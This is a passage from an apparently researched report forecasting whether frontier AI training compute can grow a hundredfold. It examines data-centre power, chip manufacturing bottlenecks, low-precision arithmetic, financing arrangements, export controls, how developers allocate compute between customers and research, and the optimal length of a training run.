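That date already looks optimistic. In the same data, nearly a million H100-equivalents were due to come online at Cedar Rapids in November 2026. That would have made Cedar Rapids one of the world's three largest sites, but it is not in Epoch AI's current top five, so the first phase has probably been delayed.

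Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin is the largest planned site in Epoch AI's ranking, at 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. Even if all its chips were as efficient as Hyperion's, a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP would take about four months there and end in autumn 2028. The same run would take more than eight months on Hyperion's first 2.8 million H100-equivalents, starting at the end of 2028. A run of 10^29 FLOP would take about nine months on the completed Hyperion, starting at the end of 2029.

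### Getting the electricity

The United States as a whole has enough electricity for these sites, at least for the next year or so. Epoch AI projected that American AI data centres would need 20–30 GW by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of the country's generation, whereas it would be half of France's and 90% of Britain's. The difficulty is getting a gigawatt or more to one place by the time the chips arrive.

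A developer can connect to the grid, build its own power plant, or do both. Many choose natural gas for their own plants because gas is fairly cheap and the plants can run all day and are relatively quick to build. A very large plant still takes two to three years, according to Epoch AI's analysis of lead times. Large American plants have historically taken two to six years, so Epoch AI assumes that AI companies can get past some of the usual delays.

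SpaceXAI got power to Colossus 2 much sooner by installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. Epoch AI thinks SpaceXAI may have picked that side of the border to get faster approval. Air-pollution rules can delay such projects, since a site that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year needs a major federal permit. Gigawatt-scale diesel generation could exceed that limit within hours, so developers mostly keep diesel for backup.

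Colossus 2's first cluster had been running for over a year when the site was reported to have a large grid connection. On 29 November 2026, Elon Musk said that a 500-kilovolt link to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the regional utility, would give the site almost another gigawatt. The TVA has not confirmed the amount, and its last documented approval was for more than 100 MW, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). Two days after Musk's statement, Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported that the site was connected.

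Abilene also combines on-site gas turbines with grid power, some of it from local wind farms. A data centre can get power that the utility could not otherwise offer by agreeing to cut its demand sharply when the grid is under strain, perhaps 1–5% of the time. If its chips stood idle for 5% of a 90-day training run, the run would finish less than five days late.

The first buildings at Meta's Hyperion campus went up in less than two years, but the site will not have power for about two more because it depends on large new plants. Meta could in principle bring in temporary turbines, as SpaceXAI did, and open part of the campus earlier, but Epoch AI does not assume this in its timeline.

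The record for IT power at a single site has grown 2.3-fold a year since mid-2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, while the record for computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold. More efficient hardware explains nearly all of the difference. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use* overview, AI hardware has become roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year, which would turn 2.3-fold growth in power into about 3.2-fold growth in computing capacity.

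The sites planned for 2028 would have about half as much power as the trend implies. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to the planned sites and found that power grew 1.5-fold a year. With the same gains in efficiency, computing capacity at the largest site would grow about 2.1-fold a year, and a hundredfold rise would take more than six years instead of four.

This is weak evidence for a slowdown, since the fit relies on five projected sites and companies may announce or speed up others. But the projected date for Hyperion, one of the five, has moved later since Epoch AI published that analysis in September.

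### Lead times for larger projects

Epoch AI expects slower growth for a more general reason. It argues that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a new model and deploying it. Small developers can rent chips almost immediately, but larger ones have to buy chips, then build data centres and power plants, and eventually pay for new chip factories.

| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time |
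|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Substantially upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

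Longer lead times slow growth because investors do not know how much money a larger model will make. If they scaled up a thousandfold in one step and the returns disappointed, they would lose heavily. Epoch AI therefore expects them to scale up perhaps tenfold at a time, and to check the revenue from each stage before paying for the next. As each stage takes longer to build, they wait longer for that evidence.

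Epoch AI illustrated the effect of longer lead times with OpenAI, which probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025. If that had kept growing at the same rate as it was then, about 2.2-fold a year, it would have reached a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Longer lead times would delay that to about 2035.

The argument applies more to a company's total compute than to its largest training run. Epoch AI thought developers could keep making their training runs five times larger each year for another year or two by giving those runs a bigger share of the total.

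Two of the three largest sites fit the table well. Abilene cost about $31 billion and took 29 months from land clearing to completion. New Carlisle took 32 months to reach its present size, at a cost of about $39 billion. Colossus 2 was built faster, with $36 billion worth of buildings and equipment running in under 16 months, when at least two years would be expected from the table.

Cost alone does not determine how long a site takes to build. SpaceXAI saved time by reusing a building, generating its own power and adding chips in stages while construction continued. Other developers can copy at least some of this, and can also apply for permits before they have the money. Epoch AI accepts that lead times might grow only half as fast as it estimated, but still expects a slowdown.

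Spending so far shows little sign of a slowdown. You's more recent estimate is that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year, faster than the 2.2-fold rate in Epoch AI's example. But companies committed much of that money before they ran into the longest lead times in the table, so this is not yet strong evidence against the argument.

SpaceX's plans for 2027 will be a much better test. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) report in *Elon Is Doing It Again* that the company now aims to have about 13 GW of data-centre capacity that year, up from 10 GW. They consider this possible and have identified sites for more than 9 GW, of which 3.6 GW was under construction in early November. By their comparison, SpaceX would add roughly as much capacity in a year and a half as Google has built since 1999.

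Colossus 2's record suggests that reaching 13 GW by the end of 2027 is very ambitious. If SpaceX broke ground on a new site in January and built it as fast as Colossus 2, the first chips would start up around September 2027, and the site would not approach 1 GW until April 2028. The 3.6 GW already under construction could plausibly be ready by the end of 2027. Most of the rest would have to come from many sites built at the same time, each faster than Colossus 2.

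If SpaceX succeeded, it would have enough capacity for a training run a hundred times as large as Grok 4's. In three months, 13 GW of Blackwell chips could perform about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. The company would have to link sites in different places and use nearly two-thirds of their combined capacity for a single run some time in 2028.

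## How many chips can be made and who pays for them

Filling the 13 GW of data centres that SpaceX wants in 2027 would take about 5 million Blackwell chips, equivalent to 13 million H100s. In the third quarter of 2026, the world bought only about 8 million H100-equivalents. Output is growing fast, but partly because chip designers have concentrated on low-precision arithmetic, and they cannot repeat that gain many times. For now, money is less of a constraint than chip supply. A machine big enough for a hundredfold larger run would cost roughly $200 billion, which a leading developer could probably finance by 2028 if its revenue keeps rising.

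### From wafer to finished chip

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the processors in nearly all leading AI chips. It builds the circuits on 12-inch silicon discs called wafers. Each wafer yields dozens of usable dies, the small rectangles that do the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating chip components puts the price of a wafer at about $20,000 for TSMC's 3 nm process and $17,500 for the older 5 nm one.

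Each die needs very fast memory beside it, or it would sit idle most of the time for lack of data. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips, mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. It now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. In the packaging stage, TSMC mounts the dies and memory stacks on one base, using a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

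It takes months to turn a finished wafer into chips running in a data centre. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes a wafer about ten weeks before the designer sells the chip, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. Installation in a data centre takes another two or three months. Chips for a run that starts at the end of March 2027 therefore had to leave TSMC's wafer lines by about the end of October 2026. Any increase in production now would come too late for a run that has to finish by the middle of next year.

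### What limits output in late 2026

The inputs have grown at very different rates. The table compares the last quarters of 2024 and 2025, using Epoch AI's estimates.

| Input | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm wafers per quarter, worldwide | 334,000 | 445,000 | 1.3× |
| 5 nm wafers per quarter, worldwide | 503,000 | 640,000 | 1.3× |
| HBM sales per quarter | $7.5 billion | $11.2 billion | 1.5× |
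| CoWoS capacity, wafers per month | 35,000–40,000 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9× |

New AI computing capacity grew 2.7-fold in 2025, faster than any of these. Chips became more powerful, and AI companies took a larger share of the wafers, leaving less for phones and other products. Dean and Patel (2025) estimated in *Thoughts on the AI buildout* that AI accounted for around $30 billion of the $110 billion in revenue that TSMC expected for 2025. Even if AI companies took everything TSMC makes, their supply would grow less than fourfold, and this gain could not be repeated.

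Packaging capacity grew fastest and wafer output slowest, and wafers now look like the tightest constraint. In early December 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told a room of customers that the company had no extra wafers. Shilov (2026) reports in *'Remember his face'* that Wei blamed a shortage of chipmaking tools, with the heads of the toolmakers ASML, Lam Research and Applied Materials present.

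The other stages have little spare capacity either. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's 3 nm, 2 nm and CoWoS lines were all short of capacity in September, with Nvidia and Apple taking most of it. Memory is scarce enough that TSMC is considering making some at Nvidia's request, according to a report by The Information quoted in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Broadcom, which helps Google produce its TPU chips, has also run short of optical components and circuit boards. *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that supplies of wafers and packaging will probably remain under pressure through 2027 and 2028.

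A sudden increase in any one input would not raise chip output much before another ran out. Most of the evidence comes from companies with an interest in blaming their suppliers, but they broadly agree that the shortage is real.

More money could eventually increase chip production. TSMC spent about $150 billion on factories and equipment over five years, and Dean and Patel calculated that Nvidia's 2025 earnings could have paid for the last three years of that spending. They call this a "fab CapEx overhang", meaning that chip factories (fabs) cost little compared with what AI companies already pay for chips. EconoTimes reports that TSMC has since raised its planned investment in the United States to $265 billion, including six wafer factories and two packaging plants in Arizona. But a new advanced factory takes four to five years, so plants that TSMC starts now will mostly add to the chip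 supply after 2030.

Suppliers also have reason to be careful, because if AI demand fell, they would own factories that nobody needed for years. Dean and Patel recall that gas turbine makers expanded in the early 2000s for a boom in electricity demand that never came, and the overcapacity almost bankrupted them. Howell (2026) raises the same risk for memory manufacturers in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, even as AI demand is causing shortages in other industries.

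### World output and a hundredfold run

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database converts different chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, up from about 16 million three months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). They therefore sold about 4 million in the last quarter of 2025.

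Epoch AI finds that quarterly chip sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, they would have reached 8 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 and would reach 10 million in the fourth. An older starting point gives nearly the same result, since Epoch AI's figures for individual chips add up to about 1.4 million in the third quarter of 2024, and two years of 2.5-fold annual growth would bring that to 8.5 million. Most of the underlying estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5.

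Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Their computing capacity equaled that of 2 million H100s and was twice what Broadcom shipped in the second quarter. That would be about a quarter of world output.

The world's stock of AI computing capacity grew about 2.6-fold in the past year. If it was 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, it should be around 50 million by the end of 2026, although some of those chips have yet to be installed. The next table compares these figures with the three targets for hundredfold growth, assuming a 90-day run in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation.

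| Target | H100-equivalents needed | Quarters of world output, at the Q3 2026 rate | Share of the world's stock at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^28 FLOP | 1.6 million | 0.2 | 3% |
| 5 × 10^28 FLOP | 8 million | 1.0 | 16% |
| 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP | 21 million | 2.6 | 42% |

A training run with a hundred times Grok 4's compute would occupy about three months of world chip output, or a year of TPU output at Broadcom's latest rate. The chips would remain usable afterwards, but someone would have to gather them for one job while customers everywhere were short of computing power.

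Frontier runs took a much smaller share of chip output in 2024, when the 100,000 H100s in a cluster were about 7% of one quarter's output. The same share in the third quarter of 2026 would give a developer nearly 600,000 H100-equivalents, enough for about 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, or seven times Grok 4's compute. For 7% to be enough for a hundredfold run, quarterly output would have to reach about 110 million H100-equivalents. If output kept growing 2.5-fold a year, that would happen around the middle of 2029, and a developer would need a larger share to do the run sooner.

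Growth already shows some signs of slowing. Total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year on average since 2022, but only threefold in 2025 and 2.6-fold in the past year. Quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 first shipped in volume, then settled at 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI also sees hints of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which only recently started shipping.

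### More chips or better chips

In its third fiscal quarter, Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs than in the second, and the average chip was about 20% more powerful, so the total computing capacity it shipped doubled. It also began shipping the next TPU, the 8i, which its chief executive considers at least comparable to Rubin, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

Over a full year, better chips may well add more computing capacity than increased packaging does. Analysts' figures imply that CoWoS packaging capacity will reach 90,000–110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, about 1.4 times the level a year earlier. For computing capacity to grow 2.5-fold, each packaged wafer would then have to provide about 1.8 times as much computing power. Rubin chips make that possible, but largely by changing the kind of arithmetic used.

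The table gives peak speeds for one chip from each of Nvidia's last three generations, in units of 10^15 operations per second.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper, 2022) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1 |
| GB200 version of Blackwell (2024) | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Rubin (2026) | 4 | 17.5 | 8.8 |

From Hopper to Blackwell, 8-bit and 16-bit speed both rose 2.5-fold. From Blackwell to Rubin, 8-bit speed rose 3.5-fold, but 16-bit speed rose only 1.6-fold. H100-equivalents count only 8-bit operations, so growth in world output measured in those units will overstate the gain for anyone who still trains in 16-bit.

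The contrast is even sharper in performance per watt. Including cooling, Hopper needed about 1,700 watts per H100-equivalent, while the Blackwell chips at Abilene need about 1,200, a 1.4-fold improvement. A Rubin rack draws about 225 kilowatts, compared with roughly 140 for a Blackwell rack. Per watt, Rubin performs 2.2 times as many 8-bit operations as Blackwell, but almost exactly the same number of 16-bit operations.

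The change in cost per operation also depends on numerical precision. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Nesov estimates that an hour on a Rubin chip costs about 1.9 times as much as an hour on a Blackwell chip, which makes low-precision operations about 1.8 times cheaper. By the same arithmetic, 16-bit operations become about a fifth more expensive. Actual prices may differ, but developers who train in 16-bit have little reason to expect large savings from Rubin.

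If Anthropic trained its recent models in 16-bit, as Nesov now thinks, moving from 16-bit on Blackwell to 8-bit on Rubin would give it seven times as much arithmetic per chip. Arithmetic per chip improves 17.5-fold from 16-bit on an H100 to 8-bit on Rubin, with a factor of 4.4 coming from the change in number format and about 4 from everything else.

But there are few bits left to remove. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16. Each reduction lets a chip do more operations at once with the same circuits and memory traffic, but makes rounding errors worse. Rubin runs 4-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 8-bit, so a developer who learned to train a large model entirely in 4-bit would gain another factor of two. After that, only 2-bit and 1-bit numbers remain. Much of the easy gain is already gone, since Epoch AI believes major AI companies now widely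 use 8-bit formats for training.

A hundredfold run would need little silicon by the standards of the whole industry. Eight million H100-equivalents are about 900,000 Rubin chips, each with two large logic dies. If a wafer yields 40 good dies, that takes 46,000 wafers, or a tenth of the world's 3 nm output in the last quarter of 2025. The wafers would cost less than $1 billion, a tiny part of the price of the finished machine. An AI company could therefore afford to outbid a phone maker for them, as long as it could also get the memory and packaging.

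### What a hundredfold machine would cost

Renting 8 million H100-equivalents for 90 days at $2 per H100-hour would cost about $35 billion. That is close to what Anthropic spends on compute in a year at its latest rate, and most of the $50 billion that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified the company would spend on compute in 2026. The $2 rate may be too low, since rental prices have risen by about 30% this year.

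But nobody rents out that many chips for three months. A developer would have to sign a lease for several years, or at least persuade someone else to build the machine, so the capital cost matters more.

Nesov estimates that a 5 GW training system would cost about $200 billion, of which $140 billion is for computing hardware and $60 billion is for buildings, power and cooling. Independent figures are close. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a 1 GW data centre at $38 billion, or $190 billion for 5 GW. According to The Information, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that a gigawatt can cost up to $50 billion, or up to $250 billion for 5 GW.

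With chips as efficient as those planned for Hyperion, 5 GW of computing equipment could perform about 8 × 10^28 FLOP in 90 days of 8-bit training. Even if a third of the power went to cooling and other overheads, the total would be 5 × 10^28, a hundred times Grok 4's compute. In 16-bit training, the full 5 GW would perform only about 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP, so the same $200 billion would buy a 36-fold scale-up instead of a hundredfold one.

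For comparison, the large cloud companies will spend nearly $700 billion on AI in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), though some of that will pay for leases, power contracts and maintenance. Their spending reached $156.1 billion in the first quarter, up from $140.6 billion the previous quarter, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives a projection of over $1 trillion for 2027. At that level, a 5 GW system would take up to a fifth of the companies' combined annual investment. That is a large share for one system, but its owner could also use it to serve customers and train other models.

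The companies that would use the 5 GW system can nearly afford it already. Nesov assumes that a year's use of computing hardware costs about a third of its purchase price, or roughly $45 billion a year for this system. Anthropic's compute spending rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second and nearly $10 billion in the third, a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. If its spending grew fourfold again by late 2027, the system would take up a little over a quarter of it. OpenAI's spending is growing more slowly, about threefold a year, but would still reach around $150 billion in 2027.

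### How long the money can keep growing

The argument that funding will limit growth depends on how quickly these sums multiply. OpenAI and Anthropic have so far expanded faster than the industry as a whole, partly by taking a larger share of the chips that others pay to install. Epoch AI argues that they will be unable to keep doing this within a few years, and that their compute can then grow only as fast as the world's.

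If total compute then had to grow fourfold a year while chips became 30% more cost-effective a year, spending would have to triple every year. The table starts from $1 trillion of AI investment in 2027, almost 1% of the world's economic output.

| Growth in new compute per year | Growth in spending per year | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3.1× | $3.1 trillion | $9.5 trillion | $29 trillion |
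| 2.5× | 1.9× | $1.9 trillion | $3.7 trillion | $7.1 trillion |
| 2.2× | 1.7× | $1.7 trillion | $2.9 trillion | $4.9 trillion |
| 1.3× | None | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |

The top row would require around a quarter of world output by 2030, which is impossible unless AI transforms the economy first. The third row assumes that the cloud companies' investment keeps growing at its present rate of about 70% a year, and even this would exceed 4% of today's world output by 2030. These companies are already near the limit of what they can fund from their own income. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings.

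Nesov applies the same reasoning to a single training system when he forecasts a slowdown after 2028. He estimates that compute per system has been growing about 3.55-fold a year, mostly because companies spend more on each one. Once spending levels off, compute per system grows only as fast as price-performance improves, about 1.4-fold a year. A hundredfold increase would then take almost 14 years.

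Cheaper chips could delay this somewhat. A large part of what AI companies pay for hardware is profit for Nvidia, and competition could reduce that profit. Nesov thinks eliminating the avoidable profit would cut the cost of a system by at most 60%. This saving would happen only once and would be worth less than three years of progress at the slower rate.

The main reply is that revenue has grown even faster than spending. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew more than fivefold, from about $9 billion at the start of 2026 to over $47 billion by May. OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). In 2025, Dean and Patel estimated that the two companies' combined AI investment, most of it through cloud partners, was about five times their revenue. They argued that a build-out has to earn back its cost over the life of the equipment,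 which is about three years for chips. On that basis, $1 trillion of investment in 2027 needs at least $330 billion of revenue a year, before running costs. The two companies' combined revenue, $72 billion on the early 2026 figures, would need to grow less than fivefold to cover the whole amount, and other companies would earn part of it.

Developers do not need the revenue first, either. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50 billion of debt funding it. About $34.5 billion pays for more than 1 GW of TPU systems. A separate company borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders, who can sell the racks if Anthropic stops paying. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres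 with a combined 1.43 GW of computing power.

The lenders accepted this mainly because larger companies share the risk. Broadcom guarantees most of the repayment on $30 billion of the TPU debt, and Google provides similar support for the rent on the data centres. The largest guaranteed part of the TPU debt pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion has no guarantee and pays 8.5%, partly because its lenders are also repaid last. Investors are therefore willing to rely directly on Anthropic's future revenue for repayment, but only for a small part of the money.

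Broadcom and its partners want to repeat the arrangement for more than 20 GW of capacity by the end of 2028, for customers including Anthropic and OpenAI. A quarter of that could be enough for a training run a hundred times larger in 8-bit arithmetic, although the chips would be spread across many sites and in use serving customers.

The guarantees will be hard to extend to 20 GW. Broadcom could owe up to $29 billion on the first deal, which covers a little over 1 GW. On the same terms, 20 GW would expose it to as much as $580 billion, almost five years of its revenue at the latest quarterly rate of $29.6 billion. The exposure shrinks as Anthropic pays off each lease, and lenders may ask for less protection once they have seen a few years of payments. But all of these deals depend on the same few customers, so they would all fail at the same time if AI revenue disappointed.

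Funding therefore looks sufficient for one 5 GW system by about 2028, but much less certain for several years of fourfold growth afterwards. The Information describes capital as already becoming the main bottleneck, ahead of computing hardware. However, chip rental prices have risen and TSMC has no spare wafers, which suggests that buyers still have money for now. If they had run out, chips would be unsold and rental prices would be falling. Broadcom does expect growth to slow. Its AI chip revenue more than tripled over the past year, and the company says it could double in 2027, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. If each dollar buys 30% more computing capacity, a doubling in revenue would still mean about 2.6 times as much capacity.

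### Chinese developers and export controls

US export controls restrict sales of the best AI chips to China, which delays a hundredfold run there by several years. Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 6% of the chips sold worldwide, according to New York Times figures quoted in *Weekly*, a chip-industry newsletter. A 90-day run with a hundred times Grok 4's compute would need about 8 million, seven times China's total. That total had been growing about 2.2-fold a year since the start of 2024, and at that rate it would pass 8 million around the middle of 2028. A run at that point would need every chip owned by every Chinese company.

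The controls also make each unit of computing more expensive. Nvidia's H20 chip, designed to comply with an earlier version of the rules, cost about half as much as an H100 but performed only 15% as many 8-bit operations. By Epoch AI's figures, a Chinese buyer therefore paid about three times as much per operation.

Chinese production has not filled the gap. Dean and Patel cite a projection by the research firm SemiAnalysis that China would ship fewer AI chips in 2026 than in 2025, mainly because it could not make enough high-bandwidth memory. Changes in US policy could matter more in the short run. At the end of 2025, Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200 chips in stock, probably to sell to Chinese customers if Washington approved the exports. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the stockpile would have increased China's computing capacity by 60%.

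## How much of the existing compute one run could take

A developer could make one training run much larger by giving it more of the existing machines, because final training runs use only a small part of a leading company's compute. On optimistic assumptions, a run that used all of OpenAI's research machines for the first half of 2027 could reach almost 90 times Grok 4's compute. With a share of those machines that OpenAI might conceivably commit, 15 to 35 times is more likely.

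### Who uses the world's AI compute

The best-known developers use less of the world's AI compute than one might expect. The table gives Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates for the end of 2025. The last two columns compare these estimates with the world's total of working AI chips, which Epoch AI put at about 16 million H100-equivalents if chips start running one quarter after sale, and about 12 million if they start after two.

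| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | 5% |
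| All five | 6.13 million | | 38% | 51% |

In May, Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's share at 10–15% and thought the five developers together probably used less than half. The newer figures are consistent with those estimates, except that the combined share slightly exceeds half if installation is slow.

OpenAI's figure is fairly reliable because the company has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres. The figures for DeepMind and Meta's lab are much rougher. Their parent companies own about a third of the world's AI compute, but Google says around half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta was using about half of its own to recommend posts and advertisements.

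Much of the remaining compute probably goes to smaller language-model developers and to companies that run open-weight models, which anyone can download. AI systems that generate images, control robots or help biologists also need chips.

A leading developer can get some of these machines quickly by renting them. Anthropic agreed this year to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, together with part of Colossus 2. It will pay up to $15 billion a year, almost as much as OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025. Deals like this can move a large cluster from one company to another within months, but there are few clusters of that size whose owners would give them up.

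Otherwise, companies' shares of the world's compute change slowly. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% and quadruple their capacity every year while the world's total triples. Their combined share would take about two and a half years to double and would reach around 80% after five years.

### How developers divide their compute

OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve customers and about half for research and development (R&D), which includes experiments and final training runs. Epoch AI estimates, based on reporting by The Information, that Anthropic spent more on R&D compute that year ($4.1 billion) than on serving customers (about $2.7 billion).

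Anthropic has since moved further in that direction. It spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

Anthropic has started to publish figures on how it allocates compute, as part of its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In one week of July 2026, safety research took about 6% of its R&D compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The other 94% includes both experiments and final runs, so the safety figure gives little indication of how large the final runs were.

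The best evidence on final runs comes from three other companies. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP used to train each company's released models, converted it to dollars using a range of chip prices and utilisation rates, and divided the result by the company's reported spending. To allow for the delay between training and release, they matched each spending period with models released one quarter later.

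| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models, whose training cost is very uncertain. Without them, its share would be about 12%. That is probably too low, because the calculation removes the cost of training Hailuo but still counts the experiments used to develop it.

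The differences between the companies are hard to interpret, because there are only three of them and the error margins are wide. A follower like MiniMax could plausibly spend proportionally less on experiments because it can learn from the leaders which ideas work, but Z.ai is also a follower and its share is close to OpenAI's.

The percentages are also shares of spending, and final runs probably take a larger share of the FLOP, because their chips are busy most of the time while experimental jobs crash, wait in queues and need debugging. But each percentage covers every model a company released in about a year, so the largest single run took a smaller share.

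A 10% share also fits what Anthropic has disclosed. If two-thirds of its compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to R&D, that R&D compute cost about $6 billion, and 10% of that is $600 million. At the earlier estimate of $140 million per 10^26 FLOP, $600 million would pay for about 4 × 10^26 FLOP across all the company's final runs, enough for one run of the size Nesov suggests for Claude Fable 5 and a few runs below 10^26 FLOP.

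### What a larger final run would cost the developer

Experiments take so much compute because a developer has to find out what works before it commits to a large run. An Anthropic researcher interviewed in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* describes passing on useful results to reduce uncertainty for the people who decide on the big runs. Developers also use R&D compute to generate synthetic training data and to train models they never release. The final run uses some of this work directly, so cutting it could make the larger model worse.

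The cost of cutting experiments can be roughly estimated. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Suppose final runs take 10% of R&D compute and experiments take the rest. If the developer raises the final runs' share to 50%, experiments keep 56% of their former compute, and software progress slows by about 23%. Raising the share to 90% slows progress by 63%.

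Even the larger cut looks tolerable if it lasts only six months. If algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, the cut would leave them about 1.4 times less efficient than they would otherwise have been, but the developer could make its final run nine times larger. The formula may well understate the damage, since it assumes that researchers can keep working productively with very little compute. But if it is roughly right, lost experiments alone do not explain why final runs stay so small.

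Developers may expect too little from a much larger run to attempt one. It could fail, or produce a model that costs too much to serve, and Kaplan believes that Anthropic could stay at the frontier without one. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, projects that the leading company will use only about 20% of its compute for training runs in 2027, compared with 35% for experiments and 20% for synthetic data.

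Taking machines away from customers would be much more expensive. Anthropic's annualised revenue was over $47 billion in May, so six months without customers would cost it more than $23 billion, and many of them might not come back. OpenAI would have to turn away around one billion users, and it still could not use every chip that runs its models. Microsoft also serves those models on its own cloud, using machines that may add about 25% to OpenAI's computing capacity but that OpenAI does not control.

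### How long a run can last

A developer can also get more compute out of the same chips by training for longer. According to Epoch AI's analysis of 38 models, frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. But a longer run has to start earlier, with older methods and hardware.

This gives the run an optimal length. Suppose a developer wants to finish on a fixed date and algorithms and hardware together improve at a continuous rate *r* per year. A run of length *L* years has to use what was available *L* years before the finish, so its effective compute is proportional to:

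*L* × e^(−*rL*)

The best length for a training run is *L* = 1/*r* years, where *r* is the continuous yearly rate at which algorithms and hardware together improve. Epoch AI assumes that each year algorithms improve threefold and hardware becomes 1.35 times as cost-effective. This makes *r* = ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4, and the best length 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Faster progress makes the best length shorter. It falls below six months if algorithms improve sixfold a year, the high end of Epoch AI's range.

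Most of the benefit comes well before 8.6 months. A run of that length uses 2.9 times as many FLOP as a 90-day run on the same number of chips, but by this formula its effective compute is only 1.5 times as high. A six-month run gets 94% of the maximum effective compute. A developer who only wanted to set a FLOP record could ignore this, but one who wanted the best model by a certain date would gain almost nothing by training for longer than six months.

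Epoch AI expects typical frontier runs to reach the limit on training length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If the trend has held, the longest runs already take about seven and a half months, and there is very little left to gain from making them longer. Developers rarely disclose how long they train, so some recent runs may have been much shorter.

Once runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would slow from the historical fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold, assuming everything else kept growing at the same rate. Developers could make up for this with more chips, and Epoch AI thinks they could add new ones partway through a run.

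### Training across several sites

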